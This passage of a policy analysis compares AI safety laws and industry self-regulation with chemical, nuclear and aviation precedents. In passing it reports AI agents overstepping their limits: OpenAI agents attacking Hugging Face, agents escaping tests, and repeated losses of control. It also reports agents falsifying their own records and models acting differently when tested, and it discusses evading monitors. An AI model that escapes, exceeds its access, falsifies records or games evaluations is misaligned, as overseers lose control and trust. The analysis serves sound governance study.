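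An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute, which is harder because Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety. The threat to federal funding may have more effect, because a state that wants the money might weaken a bill before anyone sues. So far, California has strengthened its legislation instead.

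A single national law would spare companies some duplicated work, but if Congress overrode the state laws now, it would act just before California publishes its first figures and before Illinois's audits have had time to prove useful.

### Rules that copy existing practice

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that S.B. 53 sets a low standard because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it. Critics can reasonably ask what the public gains from a law that requires what companies were already doing.

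The law does add some protection. A company now risks a penalty if it lies about its safety work or stops doing it when money becomes tight. Companies that never had a safety framework need one if they become large enough. These protections matter most when a company's incentives change, so the law could be valuable even if it looks useless while business is good.

But a law based on existing practice will have the same gaps. Developers had paid more attention to what customers could do with a finished model than to what their own agents might do during tests, and S.B. 53's definition of an incident has the same weakness. OpenAI, which opposed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, now agrees and has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

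### Rules that go out of date

S.B. 53 had been in force for little more than six months when the Hugging Face attack exposed this flaw, which seems to support the view that legislation is too slow for AI. Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, came close to conceding this. On 4 September they asked the AI companies to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, verified by third parties, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They added that the pact should not replace legislation.

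The law's duty to follow a published framework still works because companies can update the framework themselves, but its list of reportable incidents became outdated because legislators had fixed it in the statute. They had also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation. California's Department of Technology reviews the law every year, but it can only recommend changes. Europe put more of the detail in the Code, which officials can revise without amending the Act.

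California responded quickly by the standards of legislatures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including an emergency "kill switch". Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also wanted the definition of a critical incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack.

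His advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, reported two months later. They recommended that the state set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order shutdowns in an emergency, and have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors, as Random Lengths News reports in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to pass most of this.

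Bonta's lawsuit suggests another way to keep law from going out of date. The broad language of nuisance and unfair competition could cover an event that legislators drafting a specialised AI law had not foreseen. But a company cannot easily tell in advance what such broad law requires, and a court may take years to decide. A specific duty to report any unauthorised access to someone else's computer would have been quicker and fairer to everyone, including OpenAI.

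### The enforcement record to look for

California's first incident figures will be an early test of the state's reporting rule. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the official total for all developers is far below that, either the definition excludes most of these events or companies are not reporting them. An auditor with access to the companies' logs could find out which by checking, for a sample of incidents, whether each met the definition, when staff discovered it and when the company told the state.

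A count of fines would be harder to interpret, because few fines might mean either that companies obey the law or that nobody is checking. Regulators could publish how many frameworks they checked, how many faults they found without a tip from outsiders, and how long companies took to correct them. It would be especially useful to know how often a company added a test or postponed a release because of a legal duty, and what the change cost. Company records could show this if staff had to write down the reason for each decision when they made it.

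The most convincing evidence for binding rules would be a case in which a regulator or compulsory audit found a fault in a model the company was ready to use, before anyone was hurt. Several such cases at different developers would show that the rules add to the companies' own work. If thorough audits in Illinois and inspections in Europe kept finding no faults beyond those the companies had already fixed, the case for self-governance would be much stronger.

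## What self-regulation has achieved in other industries

AI companies have regulated themselves for only a few years, but chemical companies, nuclear power plants and aircraft makers have done so for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. For supporters of self-regulation, the record in nuclear power is much more encouraging than the record in the chemical industry.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

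In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes of this kind, found that trade associations impose them only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

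Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, and each company decided how much. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have satisfied the code by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress every year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the trade association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks worked in much the same way before the new laws, since each company chose its own tests and judged its own results.

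King and Lenox could measure what the programme achieved because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to it. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. To allow for differences in toxicity, they divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, and added up the results. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They compared each plant's score with the score they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

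The companies that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care program tended to be large, well known and dirtier than expected. They improved no faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. That gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies, but this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement that the program did not cause.

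Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that each company is tempted to let others do the work, because much of the harm from failed self-regulation falls on the industry as a whole. Poor performers also have a reason to join a self-regulation program, because membership makes them look like everyone else.

This second temptation makes the programme hard to evaluate. A company might join because its plants are difficult to clean up, and would then improve slowly even if the programme helped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which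 would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey would not by itself reduce pollution in Louisiana. The method would mislead if Dow learned a cleaner technique in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" examined 3,278 plants using data up to 2001. It found that membership of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of average reductions.

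The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found fewer accidents among members. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Similarly, AI companies scored better on the White House commitments that involved work customers could see.

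#### What outside certification added

Industry leaders knew that Responsible Care had a credibility problem. When Lenox presented more of his research in 2002, Terry Yosie of the trade association replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

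Later studies did not find the improvement this would suggest. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, or it may have had none, because certifiers mainly examined management systems and a company can have excellent procedures without polluting less.

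Auditors under the White House Accord will check whether a company's controls work. If they only confirm that the company has a monitoring team and a written procedure, the audit may add as little as certification seems to have added to Responsible Care. It would be more useful to let the auditors try to get an AI agent past the monitors.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that plants had to do more than obey government rules, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO has no legal authority over them. The Nuclear Regulatory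 Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the plants and can punish their owners.

INPO's inspectors include staff on loan from other nuclear companies, who know where a plant's problems are likely to be. INPO has 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. In 1991, inspectors visited each plant about every 17 months and compared it with standards stricter than the NRC's. INPO now also monitors plants continuously, using data from the plants. When inspectors find a serious gap, INPO documents the causes and works with the plant to close it.

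A company that ignores INPO faces growing pressure. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, says it works partly because of its blunt language, numerical grades and the personal involvement of chief executives. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs, and INPO can take its complaint to the company's board. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The institute gained this authority over time. Some members challenged it during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed the institute and strengthened it, according to a presentation published by CSIS.

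Self-regulation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order plants to shut down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC did its own inspection and ordered the plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

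#### Did the plants become safer?

The safety indicators improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for each year of operation, and by the early 1990s it had about one. Each shutdown means that something has gone wrong, and it puts stress on the safety equipment. Companies also have a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple one at about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO is also trying to halve the number of "consequential events" over ten years, as it regards them as precursors to more serious ones. It says the industry has beaten its target every year since 2020.

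It is much harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear company joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time. INPO may have made plants considerably safer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

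INPO also keeps its reports confidential so that plants will speak openly about their mistakes. In the two years before the GAO review, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, which left the public without the warning. In 1982, the NRC also cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. An AI industry body could cause the same problem if officials treated its private reports as a reason to publish or inspect less.

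#### Why one plant's accident threatened the others

Nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's safety. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, as Fukushima did in 2011 when it hastened the end of nuclear power in Germany. American companies also had a direct financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every other reactor to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry created and supported INPO because it recognized that one company's actions affect all the others.

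AI companies only partly share this interest. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records, and campaigners later sued five developers together. But when the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June, it left competing models on sale, so customers could switch to them. By contrast, it would be very unusual for a power company to lose customers because of a rival's accident. AI companies may therefore gain from a competitor's small accident but lose from a large one.

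A law could increase the shared interest in safety by making AI companies insure each other. Suppose six companies had to split the cost of any disaster equally, and one was considering skipping a precaution that would cut its yearly risk of a $12 billion disaster by one percentage point. Skipping it would add $120 million a year in expected harm, or $20 million for each company. The other five would together stand to lose $100 million a year, which would give them good reason to insist on the precaution and would easily cover the most thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. But the careless company's own expected loss would fall from $120 million to $20 million, assuming it could otherwise have paid in full, so sharing the cost would make it more careless unless the others could inspect it and charge it more. Nuclear plants are subject to both checks, because INPO inspects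 them and its inspections affect their insurance costs.

New nuclear companies are less interested in joining. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. So even in the industry where self-regulation has worked best, newcomers may wait to see what the official regulator will do. The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That plan will be riskier if the new companies remain outside INPO.

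### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for pilots and others to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details, looks for dangers that several people have noticed, and warns airlines and officials. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

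People have sent in well over a million reports, which is good evidence that they trust the system. We can't use the reports to work out how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. They are mainly useful for revealing dangers before someone dies. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue more broadly in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI companies could use their expertise in a similar way.

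A confidential reporting system might have helped with the AI incidents of 2026. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, and an early report of it could have led other companies to check whether their own tests were sealed. California lets some employees report serious dangers to officials, but it has no trusted body that, like NASA, collects ordinary mistakes and tells competitors what to look for. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might report the same confusing runway sign, but only a few companies could be the source of a report that 1,000 agents had escaped from a test.

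Pilots also have an incentive that AI engineers mostly lack, since they are on the aircraft when it crashes.

### Boeing's inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. Flying became much safer over the same period, so delegation can work. Many of these employees used to deal directly with the FAA, but in 2009 the agency began letting Boeing choose and manage them.

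Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, relying on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight five months later. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

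A congressional investigation found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about problems but had not told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress changed the system in 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical software, and the FAA must approve the employees who act for it.

The parallel with AI is close in some respects. OpenAI's staff understand its models better than most officials do, but they work for a company that wants to release those models. The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November are more independent than Boeing's employees were, since OpenAI does not employ them, but it still decides whom they can talk to. The FAA kept the legal power to refuse certification, which no American agency clearly has over an AI model. The crashes happened anyway because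 the people with that power did not have the information they needed.

### When companies carry out their promises

Boeing's example suggests that a company's promise to check itself is more reliable when someone else may check it too. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this idea in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a scheme that reduced penalties for companies that promised to police themselves. Short and Toffel looked at whether those plants then obeyed the law better.

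Plants were more likely to carry out their promises when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record, which had the most to improve, were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

They also found that plants more often kept promises they had made without an explicit threat of punishment. This is consistent with the value of inspection. A company that promises something to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat passes, and regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to do the work. By this reasoning, the promises Anthropic made while the government was blocking Fable 5 may be less reliable than promises it made freely, unless somebody keeps checking them.

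The study does not prove that inspections caused the better behaviour, because inspectors do not choose plants at random. The plants also had a legal standard to meet. An American AI company may have no comparable standard, so an inspector might only be able to check it against the company's own framework.

### The conditions that recur

In the article for the Tuck School of Business, King says that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, assess members clearly and impartially, and have a way to change their rules. Many also use third parties to check compliance. The cases above suggest similar features, plus a shared reputation in the case of nuclear power.

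| Condition | Evidence from other industries | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Emissions data exposed Responsible Care's weakness; INPO could track shutdowns | Partly met: companies measure jailbreaks and some dangerous skills, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
| Outside checks | INPO's inspectors came from other companies; Boeing managed its own | Partly met: METR and others have some access, and the Accord's auditors are due by 31 December |
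| Sanctions | INPO could press for a shutdown; Responsible Care had expelled nobody by the time of the first study | Absent from the Accord; available in law in Europe and, on a smaller scale, in California |
| Shared reputation | Strong in nuclear power, weaker in chemicals | Partly met: a major disaster could hurt every company, but a small one may help competitors |
| A regulator in reserve | The NRC could shut a plant that ignored INPO | Present in Europe; American officials have used export controls, on a doubtful legal basis |

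The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. Nuclear power had all five at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Outside checks alone seem to have done little for Responsible Care, which suggests that checkers need to measure results and that bad results need to have consequences. The White House Accord currently relies on an outside check with no penalty, the condition with the weakest record.

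A backup regulator also needs the power to act. World Nuclear News quotes William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, praising INPO as an important complement to government regulation, not a substitute. If an AI industry body found a dangerous model in the United States today, it could tell the Commerce Department, but the department might have to stretch export law again to act.

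### Where the comparison fails

AI changes much faster than nuclear power. An American reactor runs for decades, and what INPO learns at one often applies to others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, it could release nearly seven flagship models in the 17 months between two of INPO's early inspections. An AI inspector would have to monitor companies continuously, as INPO now does, and keep redesigning the tests.

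There are few enough frontier AI developers that an auditor could examine all of them, but the small number also makes it much harder to borrow inspectors from competitors. When INPO was founded, most American power companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one could study another's plant without helping their employer take its customers. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Expelling a member would also be awkward if it made the most capable model, because the industry body could no longer inspect the company it most needed to watch.

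Measurement is the most serious problem for the near future. An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July. A reactor, by contrast, cannot hide an unplanned shutdown, and a chemical plant does not release less chlorine because someone is measuring it. King and Lenox needed ten years of data on thousands of plants to show that Responsible Care was not working, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

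The industries also learned from disasters that were terrible but limited. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but killed no one immediately, and it frightened the other companies into founding INPO within nine months. Boeing's system changed after 346 deaths. The attack on Hugging Face warned AI companies while doing fairly little damage, but it offers little evidence about how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. No accident of that kind has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate the danger, set an insurance premium or tell a good safeguard from a bad one, and the first could be far worse than Three Mile Island.
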